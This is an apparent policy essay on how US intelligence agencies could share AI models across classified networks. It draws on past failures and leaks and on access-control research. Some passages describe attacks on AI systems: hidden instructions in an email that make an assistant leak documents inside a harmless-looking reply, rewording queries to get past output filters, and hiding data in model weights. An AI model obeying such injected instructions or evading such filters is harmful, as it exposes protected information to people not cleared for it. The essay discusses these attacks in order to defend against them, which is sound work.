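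Another FBI analyst found the old cables that summer, after a CIA official asked her to review the files in her free time. Jane then asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. She also told an experienced Cole investigator that he could not join the search because he worked on criminal cases. The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The investigator could have searched under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him. The search went instead to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

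So by August the law allowed the sharing that mattered, but the staff believed it did not. The rules on sharing AI models are at least as complicated, and an analyst who is unsure of the rules will probably also refuse to share. A marking on a model would have to show clearly who may receive the model and who can grant an exception.

Better sharing might still not have prevented the attacks. The Commission doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist would have been enough, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives failed to enter the country. But it thought that detaining the two men could have derailed the plan.

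### The reforms of 2004

The 9/11 Commission blamed much of the failure on the "need to know" principle, which assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Staff could also be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The Commission wanted each report to begin with the version that could be shared most widely, with sources and methods held separately. Any user could then ask for more, and each query would leave a record. Agencies would keep their own databases but let others search them, and would control access to the data rather than to the whole network. The Commission thought the technology for this already existed but the rules still had to be written.

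By December 2004, Congress and the courts had removed most of the "wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators. That month Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence, gave the National Counterterrorism Center a statutory basis and ordered the creation of an "information sharing environment" for terrorism information.

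The advice about shareable versions is hard to apply to AI models, because nobody can redact the weights. The nearest equivalent is probably to share in stages. An agency would first describe the model to other agencies, then let them query it, and hand over the weights only where a job requires them.

The best evidence that the reforms worked comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk government activities in 2005 and removed it in 2017, after finding that the agencies had met all five of its criteria: committed leadership, enough capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. The auditors could check whether the government had built and supervised systems for sharing information, but not how many attacks those systems had stopped.

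In the middle of those twelve years, on Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, and the attack revealed a different weakness. A White House review found that counterterrorism analysts could already see the relevant reports but had not put them together. A misspelling of Abdulmutallab's name had also led the State Department to believe at first that he had no valid visa.

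The 9/11 Commission described one earlier success. In the last weeks of 1999, when officials feared attacks around the millennium, information about terrorism "flowed widely and abundantly", even from the FBI, which otherwise shared almost nothing. The agencies did this under the old laws, so pressure from leaders may matter as much as new structures. Even so, the CIA lost track of Mihdhar in January 2000.

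### Curveball, a source nobody had checked

Between 2000 and 2003, US agencies widely shared false reports from an Iraqi émigré in Germany, code-named "Curveball", who described mobile factories for biological weapons. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, interviewed him and passed the results to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent about 100 reports to the rest of the intelligence community.

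That branch never tried to check him. Its officials later called it a "conduit" and said the analysts who read the reports were responsible for judging the source. The analysts could judge only whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, which it mostly was. Neither group established whether he had been in a position to know what he claimed. The BND would not let Americans question him. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, the BND also refused to vouch for the material or give the CIA the original transcripts.

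There were warnings about his reporting. In 2001, satellite images of the site he had described showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took. Analysts set the images aside, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. CIA analysts working on biological weapons saw these doubts, but the CIA did not share many of the underlying messages with analysts at other agencies.

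The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject, and two other people one each. The estimate also used a further source, whom officials had judged to be a fabricator months earlier. It described Curveball as "credible", which apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have concluded that he was reliable.

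In December 2002 a CIA operations manager argued at a heated meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, an Iraqi informant who had told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The agency's weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and the analyst prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. After the invasion, investigators examined two captured trailers suspected of being such laboratories and found that the Iraqis had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

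German and American officials later disagreed about who was at fault. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior BND officials said they had warned the Americans, and that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. The BND officials had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. But a CIA division chief also told the official US inquiry that in autumn 2002 a German representative had privately called Curveball a possible fabricator, and had said his service would deny it if pressed. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said the division chief never passed this on to him. In 2007 ODNI began to require analysts to describe the quality of their sources in finished reports.

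The same confusion could easily arise over a shared model. If the NSA's register entry described its translator as "tested", the FBI might think the translator was fit for court evidence, when the NSA had only checked that it ran and gave sensible output. Agencies that share data also share its errors, so agreement between their models would not be independent confirmation.

### One wrong form

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form nominating Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, for several watch lists. The form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear, but Kelley ticked the lists he wanted her on. Judge William Alsup (2014) found in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* that Kelley had meant to put her on four lists, including the one that consular staff check for visas and two that go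 to Canada and Australia. His mistake kept her off those four and put her on the no-fly list and a border inspection list.

Police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005 and held her for about two hours. An official then told her that her name was off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day. In March she could not board a flight from Malaysia back to the United States because the government had revoked her student visa. At trial the government conceded that she had never been a threat. Kelley learned about his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it.

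An expert witness for Ibrahim called the form's design odd in an account published by Just Security, a law and policy journal. Salon's *No-fly list nightmare's suspicious explanation* (2014) quotes Alsup as calling the error "the start of all problems" in her case. The error clearly explains her arrest. It is less certain that it explains the loss of her visa, because Kelley had always meant to put her on the consular list, and she might have lost the visa even if the form had been completed correctly.

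The people who relied on the lists could not have spotted the mistake, because the entries did not record what Kelley had intended. Taking her name off the no-fly list did not restore her visa. Alsup ordered the government to search its records and correct them. A model register could have the same problem. If a clerk wrongly recorded the NSA's translator as trained only on public broadcasts, other agencies might install it on networks that were not approved for intercepted calls. Correcting the register later would not lead to the removal of those copies unless the register also recorded where each one had gone.

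Ibrahim sued in January 2006, and it took two appeals and a trial to reveal the mistake. Few people on a secret list could do that, so her case is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

### The diplomatic cables

After the September 11 attacks, the State Department made many of its diplomatic cables searchable on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to the Secret level. Soldiers and analysts outside the State Department could then read them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used a free download program to copy about 250,000 of the cables. She sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan.

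Manning had a clearance and a valid login. Her job concerned Iraq, but she downloaded cables from embassies all over the world without setting off an alarm. The Army arrested her in May 2010 after she described the copying online to an acquaintance, who told the authorities. WikiLeaks began publishing the cables in November.

The 9/11 Commission had wanted wide access, with controls on the data and a record of each query. SIPRNet's users got wide access with few of the controls. The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from the network, which protected the cables but also shut out lawful users. Pentagon officials told the Senate in March 2011 that they had disabled copying to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet computers.

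President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011 to add the missing controls while keeping the sharing. It made each agency responsible for both sharing and protecting classified information on its networks. Every agency had to appoint a senior official to oversee this, set up a programme to detect misuse by insiders, and assess its compliance. The order also created an interagency task force on insider threats under the Attorney General and the DNI, and made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for developing technical safeguards. Minimum standards followed in 2012 and included monitoring users' activity on classified networks.

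The order did not end large leaks. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Monitoring is of little use if managers do not act on the results, and Teixeira kept his access even after his supervisors noticed him taking notes on intelligence he did not need and warned him about it.

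Copying a model may also be harder to notice. Manning's thousands of downloads from unrelated embassies formed a pattern that software could have flagged, whereas a 140 GB weights file is a single download. It would be conspicuous on a quiet network, but not on one where engineers move such files every day. A 35 MB adapter would hardly stand out on any network.

### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing thousands of documents about the CIA's tools for breaking into phones, computers and televisions. The source was Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped build such tools. Prosecutors said his managers had taken away his administrator rights after a workplace dispute. In April 2016 he restored part of the system to an earlier state in which he still had those rights, and copied the backup files. A jury convicted him in 2022.

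A CIA task force reviewed the loss, and Senator Ron Wyden published parts of its October 2017 report in 2020. The task force found that the specialist unit had put building new tools ahead of protecting them. Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, staff shared administrator passwords, users could access old data indefinitely, and there were no effective controls on removable media.

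The CIA also did not monitor users' activity on the network, more than four years after Executive Order 13587. As a result, it could not determine how much it had lost, and the task force's estimate ranged from 180 GB to 34 terabytes. The agency learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if Schulte had instead given the files to a foreign government, the CIA might still not have known.

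### The NSA's exploits and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA. It is still not publicly known how the group got them. On 14 April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. EternalBlue let an intruder run programs on another machine without a password.

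Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, 28 days after the release, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts. In June another group used the same exploit in NotPetya, an even more destructive attack. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

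In November 2017 the White House published the rules officials use to decide whether to report a software flaw to the manufacturer or keep it secret for spying. The NSA also advises other agencies on security, so its loss shows that even an agency with security expertise can fail to protect what it holds.

### How far stolen weights resemble stolen tools

A hacking tool, like a file of model weights, works for anyone who has a copy. A thief can copy either and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, as happened at the CIA. A model's large size may not prevent theft, because even the CIA's lowest estimate of what was taken, 180 GB, is more than a 70-billion-weight model takes up.

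Once Microsoft's customers had installed the fix, EternalBlue no longer worked against their computers. There is no comparable fix for a stolen model. If a foreign service obtained the NSA's translator, the stolen copy would keep working just as well even if the NSA retrained its own, and would lose value only as the dialect changed or better translators became available.

A thief also needs more equipment to use a stolen model than to use EternalBlue, which ran on an ordinary computer. Running a model with 70 billion weights takes at least two specialised chips with 80 GB of memory each, and running one with a trillion weights takes at least 25. This hardware would be harder for a lone criminal to get than for a government.

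Using an exploit can also give it away, because the code has to reach the target's computer. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The group may have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed. By contrast, the NSA can run its translator on intercepted calls without sending the weights to anyone it listens to. Sharing copies with other agencies gives up part of that advantage, because the weights could also leak from each new holder.

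The harm from a theft would often be different too. Criminals could use EternalBlue to attack hospitals directly, while a translation model cannot break into computers. But the people the NSA listens to could run the stolen model on their own speech, find the expressions it gets wrong and start using them. They might also recover some of the training data. A model built to find software flaws would be much more comparable to EternalBlue.

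These two thefts are evidence of what happens when such files are lost and which habits make a loss likely. Two cases are too few to estimate the probability of theft, which depends on the attacker and the defences.

### The breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and ODNI use to analyse open-source intelligence, which comes from the internet, commercial satellites, data brokers and similar sources. Starks (2026) confirmed the breach in an article for the news site CyberScoop, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. A source told him that the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks or information. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, cited one person who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption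 was over.

A CIA official told the Washington Examiner that there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network" and that no classified systems were affected, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). The CIA declined to comment to CyberScoop. Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, reports that it was unclear who was responsible or what specific information the intruders had obtained. Backus and Miller (2026), in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, cite the Times as reporting that the breach was believed to have exposed information at other agencies as well. None of these accounts mentions AI models or weights.

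That month, the FBI was also investigating an apparent hack of a national law enforcement database, and an internal NSA network for classified information went offline for a time. CyberScoop counts the NSA incident among a series of intrusions, while Cooper describes it only as an outage. The administration denied that the wider series of outages was a coordinated attack. Jay Clayton, the DNI, attributed the outages largely to a rush to patch systems against hackers equipped with AI.

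The data in an open-source system are mostly public or for sale, but the records of how analysts use them are not. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an intruder who could see analysts' searches would learn about US intelligence priorities and blind spots. He was speaking generally, and nobody has confirmed that the intruders saw any searches. If several agencies shared a hosted model, its query logs would help them catch another leaker like Manning, but would reveal just as much to anyone who stole them.

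## Designing an exchange across classified networks

Manning could copy embassy cables unrelated to her work because the network checked little beyond her login. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have developed stricter rules meant to keep secrets from the wrong people even when a user or program misbehaves. If agencies applied these rules literally to AI models, few people could use a model trained on several agencies' data. Much of the work of designing an exchange is therefore choosing which exceptions to allow.

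### Rules for secrecy and integrity

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a series of reports that set out a mathematical model of a secure computer. The finished Bell-LaPadula model has two main rules. Nobody may read information above their own clearance ("no reading up"), and a program with access to information at one level may not write to a lower one ("no writing down"). Without the second rule, a malicious program that a Top Secret analyst ran by mistake could copy everything the analyst may read into an Unclassified file.

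*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) extended this approach to information flow in general. It defines information as flowing from A to B whenever A affects the value of B. Information from every transcript that changed a model's weights has therefore flowed into the model, and may flow on into its answers.

Each piece of information has a label, which for US secrets would consist of a level and a set of compartments. One label covers another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. The labels form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a single lowest label that covers both. Whatever a computer produces from several inputs takes the lowest label that covers them all:

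(level₁, C₁) ⊕ (level₂, C₂) = (the higher of the two levels, C₁ ∪ C₂)

Suppose the NSA trains its translator on Secret transcripts in compartment X and Top Secret transcripts in compartment Y. The label of the model is then:

(Secret, {X}) ⊕ (Top Secret, {Y}) = (Top Secret, {X, Y})

An FBI analyst with a Top Secret clearance and admission to X could not use this model, even though the analyst is allowed to read every Secret transcript behind it. Hosted access would not help, because the analyst could send a question up to the model but could not get the answer back down.

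ODNI's directive on AI applies the same rule by default to models that might reveal their training data. It makes an exception for models that probably would not reveal anything, whereas Denning counts any effect of the data as a flow. The combined label can also be too low. Under the executive order on classification, a compilation may need a higher level than any single item in it, for instance if a hundred Confidential facts together reveal a Secret operation.

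Denning's scheme includes a proof that if every step obeys the flow rule, any sequence of steps does too. The proof assumes correct labels and leaves out "covert channels", such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. Sandhu's tutorial *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* also puts them outside the scope of these rules. On a shared host, one agency might infer from slow responses that another is in the middle of an operation.

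Kenneth Biba later reversed the two rules to protect integrity, the trustworthiness of information. In his model, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a softer version for AI systems, in which a model that reads untrusted data drops to a lower integrity level and may no longer authorise actions that need a high one.

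Together, the secrecy and integrity rules can stop all movement between two networks. For example, a Top Secret network might accept only carefully tested models, while researchers on an Unclassified network try out models from the internet. The secrecy rules stop models from moving down to the Unclassified network, and the integrity rules stop them from moving up. Yet the White House memorandum directs agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models, many of which would have to move up. Somebody must therefore have the power to raise a model's integrity label after testing it and to lower a secrecy label after a review, but the rules don't specify when to do either.

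### How pooling shrinks the audience

Companies have a similar problem with confidential files. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, proposes that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. This is safe because such a person can learn nothing from the model that they were not already allowed to read. But if a company trains a model on all its files, there may be nobody who is allowed to use it.

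To see how quickly the audience shrinks, suppose 10,000 people in the participating agencies hold Top Secret clearances. Of these, 3,000 have access to compartment X, 2,000 to Y and 1,000 to Z, each independently of the others.

| Training data | Documents | Permitted users | Documents × users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40,000 | 3,000 | 120 million |
| X and Y | 70,000 | 600 | 42 million |
| X, Y and Z | 80,000 | 60 | 4.8 million |

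People who work on the same target tend to join the same compartments, so real admissions overlap more than this and the decline would be less steep.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the combination with the largest number of documents multiplied by users, which in this example is X alone. Finding the best combination exactly is computationally very hard, so they use a shortcut. It takes each existing access list in turn, selects every document open to everyone on it, and then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, which fine-tunes models on a company's own files. The method treats all documents as equally valuable, which would mislead an intelligence agency if the 10,000 documents in Z were the only ones from a particular region.

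Similarly, a model meant for several networks can contain only material that all of them may hold. If one network may hold material up to Top Secret from X, and another may hold material up to Secret from X and Y, a model that runs on both can contain at most Secret material from X.

### One adapter per compartment

An agency could train a separate model for each compartment instead of pooling the data. But a user admitted to several compartments would want a model trained on all of them, and m compartments can form up to 2^m combinations, so twenty compartments could require more than a million models.

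*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that trains one adapter per compartment on top of a public base model. When a user asks a question, the system picks the few most relevant adapters from those the user may access and combines either their outputs or their weights. The system must meet a standard called "non-interference", which means that replacing all the data a user may not see must not change the probability of any possible answer to that user.

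Their design meets this standard because forbidden data never enter the calculation. They tested it on online discussions and software repositories, treating each forum or repository as a compartment. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, where lower is better. Perplexity improved by 38% on the discussions and by 44% to 62% on the code, compared with a model trained only on public data. When the adapters ran in parallel, answers took at most 1.9% longer.

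The choice of adapters can reveal information about the data used to choose them. Denning illustrates this kind of leak with a program that contains the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0", where b starts with a nonzero value. Anyone who looks at b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. To prevent such leaks, Tiwari and colleagues let the selector use information only from compartments that the user may access.

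*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) does not follow that rule. The researchers trained one adapter for each of 21 websites and fitted their selector on samples from all of them, including those that a given user is not allowed to see. The leak is probably small, but the system falls short of non-interference. Their results show that the adapters keep knowledge separate in normal use. Mistral, one of the four base models they tested, completed documents with a perplexity of 1.9 with the matching adapter and 28.2 without it. They did not measure what a determined attacker could extract.

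A drawback of separate adapters is that none of them learns from connections between compartments. If compartment X contains a man's nickname and compartment Y contains his telephone number, neither adapter can learn that they belong together. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) also found in *DOMBA* that training separately for each access level can make models much less useful, because each has so little data to learn from.

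Segal and colleagues split the access levels in half and train one model on each half. To choose the next word, the system combines the two models' scores using an average that stays close to the lower score. Suppose a source's name scores 100 in the model trained on it and 1 in the other. An ordinary average would be 50.5. The harmonic mean, one of the averages they propose, is 2 × 100 × 1 / (100 + 1) ≈ 1.98, so the name remains unlikely to appear. For users with access to a particular level, the system also trains the other model on that level's documents, so that the two models can both give high scores to what the documents contain.

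The paper proves a limit on how far a secret in one half of the data can raise the probability of any word. The limit protects a secret only if the other half doesn't contain it. That is a realistic assumption for the paper's test data of film reviews and recipes, but a poor one for intelligence, where an NSA intercept and a CIA report often concern the same person. Agencies would have to put overlapping compartments in the same half, and if most compartments overlap, they cannot be divided.

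Other designs control access to a model that already contains everything. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a user's key determines which adapter the system uses. With a wrong key or none, the system revealed much less personal information from emails, court cases and reviews. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead adjusts a single model's internal activity according to the user's permissions. Both could be useful on a host the supplying agency controls. A recipient with all the weights could skip the key check or turn off the adjustment, so the NSA should send each agency only the adapters it is allowed to have.

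A receiving agency would also want to measure whether the separation works. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) offers two measures. One uses attacks that try to determine whether particular examples were in the training data, and the other compares the model's usefulness with and without the right permissions. A good score is evidence against leaks but does not rule them out.

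### Keeping secrets out of the weights

An agency can avoid the problem by not training on the sensitive documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The system can check the user's permissions before it fetches anything, as an ordinary database does. It then labels each answer based on the question and the documents used to produce it. A translation that used a Top Secret report from Y would be Top Secret with Y, while the restaurant booking would stay at Secret. The agency can also easily delete expired documents, which mostly avoids Feldman's retention problem.

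The access check must cover everyone who will see the answer. Bhatt and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. Instructions hidden in Bob's email make the assistant fetch documents that Alice may read but Bob may not, and conceal their contents in a harmless-looking reply. They warn that this can work even if people review both the email and the reply. The system should therefore fetch only documents that both Alice and Bob may read. If an NSA analyst used an assistant to answer an FBI request, the system would have to check the FBI recipient's permissions too.

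Software that enforces such checks can be proved correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for systems built around AI models and proves the language's information-flow guarantee, using the proof-checking program Lean to verify the proof. The guarantee covers the software that calls the model, but not what a user could learn from whether a program finishes. It also cannot correct a mislabeled document.

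Some jobs still need training rather than retrieval. Tiwari and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work better for large amounts of material and for unfamiliar terminology, and they note that adding documents to each question increases the computation needed to answer it. The NSA's system could retrieve a glossary of idioms, but it would probably have trouble learning the sounds of a new dialect from a few retrieved recordings.

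In March 2026 the news site The Decoder, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, wrote that the Pentagon had until then let commercial models read classified data but not learn from it, and was now discussing plans for AI companies to train military versions on such data after first testing them on unclassified material. The training would take place in a data centre approved for classified projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. According to a summary of the same report on daily.dev, experts consider leaks to the public internet manageable, but leaks between military departments with different clearances harder to control. Agencies that exchange models would face this problem of leaks between clearances on a larger scale.

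### Filters and reviewers

With hosted access, the supplying agency can place a filter between the model and its users. The filter can block known code names, telephone numbers and long passages copied from the training data. Bhatt and colleagues point out that it cannot determine whether an answer came from material the user is not allowed to see. A paraphrase can get past the filter because it contains none of the blocked words. If the model produces 2,000 answers with compartmented content a month, a filter that catches 99.9% of them will still miss about two, and an attacker can keep rewording a question until an answer gets through.

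The other exception is formal downgrading, in which an authorised person reviews something and lowers its label. The soundness of a downgrade depends on that person's judgement. A critic of the Bell-LaPadula model pointed out in the 1980s that a system could satisfy its definition of security while lowering every label on request. Bell replied in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* that the critic had misunderstood what kind of model it was and had made errors of reasoning.

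Officials read a document to decide whether it can be downgraded, but they could not learn what a model contains by reading its 70 billion weights. They can instead review the training data before training starts, or test the finished model for leaks, though a model that passes could still leak information the tests missed. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data from compartment Y.

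Reviewing individual answers is more practical, and software can do some of it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI model judges whether a proposed output is unrelated to the protected records. The system leaked very little in tests, although a wrong judgment could still release a secret. It uses a limited set of records, whereas a reviewer of the NSA's fine-tuned translator would have to compare each answer with tens of thousands of transcripts.

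### From registration to transfer

Suppose the NSA chooses adapters. It starts with a base model whose weights are public, trains one adapter on the Secret transcripts from X and another on the Top Secret transcripts from Y, and offers both adapters to other agencies.

Each adapter is first registered in the exchange's catalogue. The entry should name the exact version of the base model, the security labels and originators of the training data, the tests, and any limits set by licences or privacy rules. It should also include a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the adapter file that would change if anyone altered the file. The entry needs its own security label, because even the name of the dialect an adapter covers may be secret.

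Next, the NSA labels the files, marking the first adapter Secret with X and the second Top Secret with Y. To keep the first adapter at Secret, the NSA should train it on a Secret network, because staff have to treat anything from a Top Secret network as Top Secret until someone reviews it. Building a model on the lowest suitable network and copying it up is generally easier than moving it down from a higher one later.

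The file has to pass through a cross-domain system to reach another network. Nextgov's *Bridging the gap* (2025) reports that the US government's definition of these systems covers accessing information in place as well as transferring it, so agencies may also need one to use a model hosted on another network. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, these systems block everything by default. A typical one accepts a file from an approved sender, checks that it follows a fixed set of rules, rebuilds or cleans it, passes it through a "data diode" that allows data to move in only one direction, and records the decision. Two-way traffic should use two physically separate paths.

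The structure of a weights file is easy to check. The file usually starts with a list of the matrices, their sizes and the type of number they contain, followed by the numbers themselves. A cross-domain system can confirm that the sizes match the length of the file and that the file contains no program code, since hidden code is one way to attack a recipient. *Content Filtering* (2025), a section of the GCSB's security manual for New Zealand, says the risk of a transfer depends partly on how sure an agency can be that its filters work. *Secure AI Data Aggregation and Model Transfer*, from the security company Everfox, already advertises ways to bring two common weight formats, Safetensors and GGUF, into classified networks.

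An adapter that has memorised a telephone call can have the same size and format as one that has not, and its numbers can look similar. A search for forbidden words finds nothing, because the weights contain no words. The Australian Signals Directorate warns more generally that a cross-domain system handling complex data is unlikely to rule out hidden messages and can only reduce how much information they carry.

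Someone could hide 70 billion bits, or 8.75 GB, in a model with 70 billion weights by using only the last binary digit of each weight. That is enough for more than a million documents of a thousand words each. The system could randomise those digits, probably with little effect on the model's accuracy. But the model's fingerprint would no longer match, so the system would have to record a new one and link it to the original. Randomising the digits also would not remove a telephone call that the model has memorised.

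One advantage of hosted access is that text is much easier to inspect than weights. A translation crosses the boundary as a few sentences that a filter or a person can read. A copied model crosses only once, but everything it contains crosses with it.

Agencies cannot assume that their existing equipment is suitable for exchanging weights. The Australian Signals Directorate says that approval of a cross-domain system for one purpose does not carry over to another, so a system that safely passes office documents would need a new assessment for weights. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), describes cross-domain security as an approach to the risks in an organisation's data flows, which no single appliance can eliminate. Carrying the file across on a disk creates the same risks and usually skips the filtering and detailed logging. This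 guidance is engineering judgement, based on experience that the agencies mostly keep secret.

### Access, logs and updates

Once the adapter has arrived, the exchange has to decide who may use it. Labels are too coarse, because thousands of people may be cleared for X and only a few of them need a translator. Attribute-based access control, as *LLMAC* (2026) defines it, decides each request from facts about the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A rule might allow someone to run the first adapter if they have a Secret clearance and admission to X, work on an approved investigation, have completed privacy training and are using an FBI computer on the right network.

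Such rules are flexible but hard to verify, and they can drift from the original policy as officials add exceptions. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, therefore sets the outer limit with the Bell-LaPadula rules and uses attributes only to narrow access further. This is sensible for an exchange too, because a badly written attribute rule could then admit the wrong person from inside compartment X but could not admit anyone from outside it.

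*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes a common design in which one part of a system decides on access and another enforces the decision. An exchange could keep one policy for all agencies and have each enclave enforce it locally. If a model were copied from the NSA to the FBI, the NSA would have to rely on the FBI to enforce the policy on that copy.

Each enforcement point should log who used which version and for what purpose, as well as what the system refused. A query log must be labeled at least as restrictively as its most sensitive query, so the NSA cannot simply collect logs from every network in one place. It could instead ask the FBI for daily totals, which might reveal unusual activity without showing what the FBI was investigating.

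Each update requires repeating much of the process. If the NSA adds Top Secret recordings to the first adapter's training data, the adapter's label rises and the FBI's investigators can't access the new version. They could keep the old one, but the two agencies would be using different translators and might disagree about what a caller said. Replacing the base model takes more work, because every adapter made for the old one has to be retrained.

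### Withdrawing a model

The NSA may have to withdraw an adapter because it finds an error, a document in the training data has expired, or the adapter turns out to contain material from the wrong compartment. The last case is a "spillage", and the White House memorandum includes recovery from data spillage in its definition of AI incident response. Using separate adapters limits how much has to be retrained. When Fleshman and colleagues deleted a document, they had to retrain only the adapter that had used it, which amounted to less than 0.1% of the base model's weights.

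If other agencies hold copies of the weights, the NSA has to ask each one to delete the file and its backups and to confirm the deletion. It also has to find any models derived from those weights. If the FBI has trained the adapter further on its own recordings, the FBI's version still contains what the NSA wanted to remove, under a different name and fingerprint. The catalogue must therefore record which models came from which others. The agencies may also have to delete saved translations that contain the spilled material.

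In an article about the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude, Scientific American reports that the hardest work starts after the model is gone, when staff have to rewire everything built around it. Claude mostly worked as a chatbot on top of other software. A translation model that automatically feeds its output into several case-management systems would be harder to remove, so agencies should keep a tested replacement for any shared model they cannot do without.

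### Protected hardware

Special hardware could give the NSA some control over a copied model. The research organisation RAND recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights and regular checks that nobody has altered them. Encryption protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but an ordinary computer must decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator could then copy them.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps the model in a protected part of its memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. Before the model starts, the processor produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. The NSA could check the attestation and release the decryption key only to a machine in the FBI's data centre that is running approved software. The FBI could then use the translator without seeing the weights, and the NSA would not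 see the FBI's questions. If the NSA withdrew the model, it could refuse to issue the key again.

This arrangement protects the file but not the information in the answers. A user who can ask the model questions can still try to extract a memorised call, and the label rules still apply. An observer may also learn something from the timing of answers or the machine's power use. The agencies have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the weights, especially to someone with physical access to the machine. The hardware would also run a tampered translator as reliably as a sound one.

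### Central store or federated catalogue

The phrase "accessible across multiple enclaves" in the White House memorandum could describe two different designs. In a central store, agencies send their models to one place, where others download or query them. In a federated catalogue, the agencies share an index, but each model stays with the agency that supplied it until someone with permission requests it.

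A central store needs fewer connections than direct exchange. Six enclaves need 15 links to exchange models directly with each other, but only six to connect to a central store. If users query the models there, the store also has the advantages of hosted access, and small agencies do not need their own specialists to run models.

If one store holds models from every compartment, a single intruder or administrator could reach everything. The lattice rule makes this worse, because the store needs a label that covers every compartment, and very few people could lawfully administer it. Gateways have the same problem because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a gateway takes on the highest classification of the networks it connects. Its earlier guidance says that one large cross-domain system for a whole organisation is harder to design and assure than separate links, has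 more points of attack, and makes it harder to keep different flows apart.

That guidance also describes a more ambitious central store, a "multi-level" system that holds information with many different labels and enforces the rules for each item. Such systems are expensive and hard to secure because every label has to stay correct for as long as the information exists. Governments more often use a separate network for each classification level, which is simpler.

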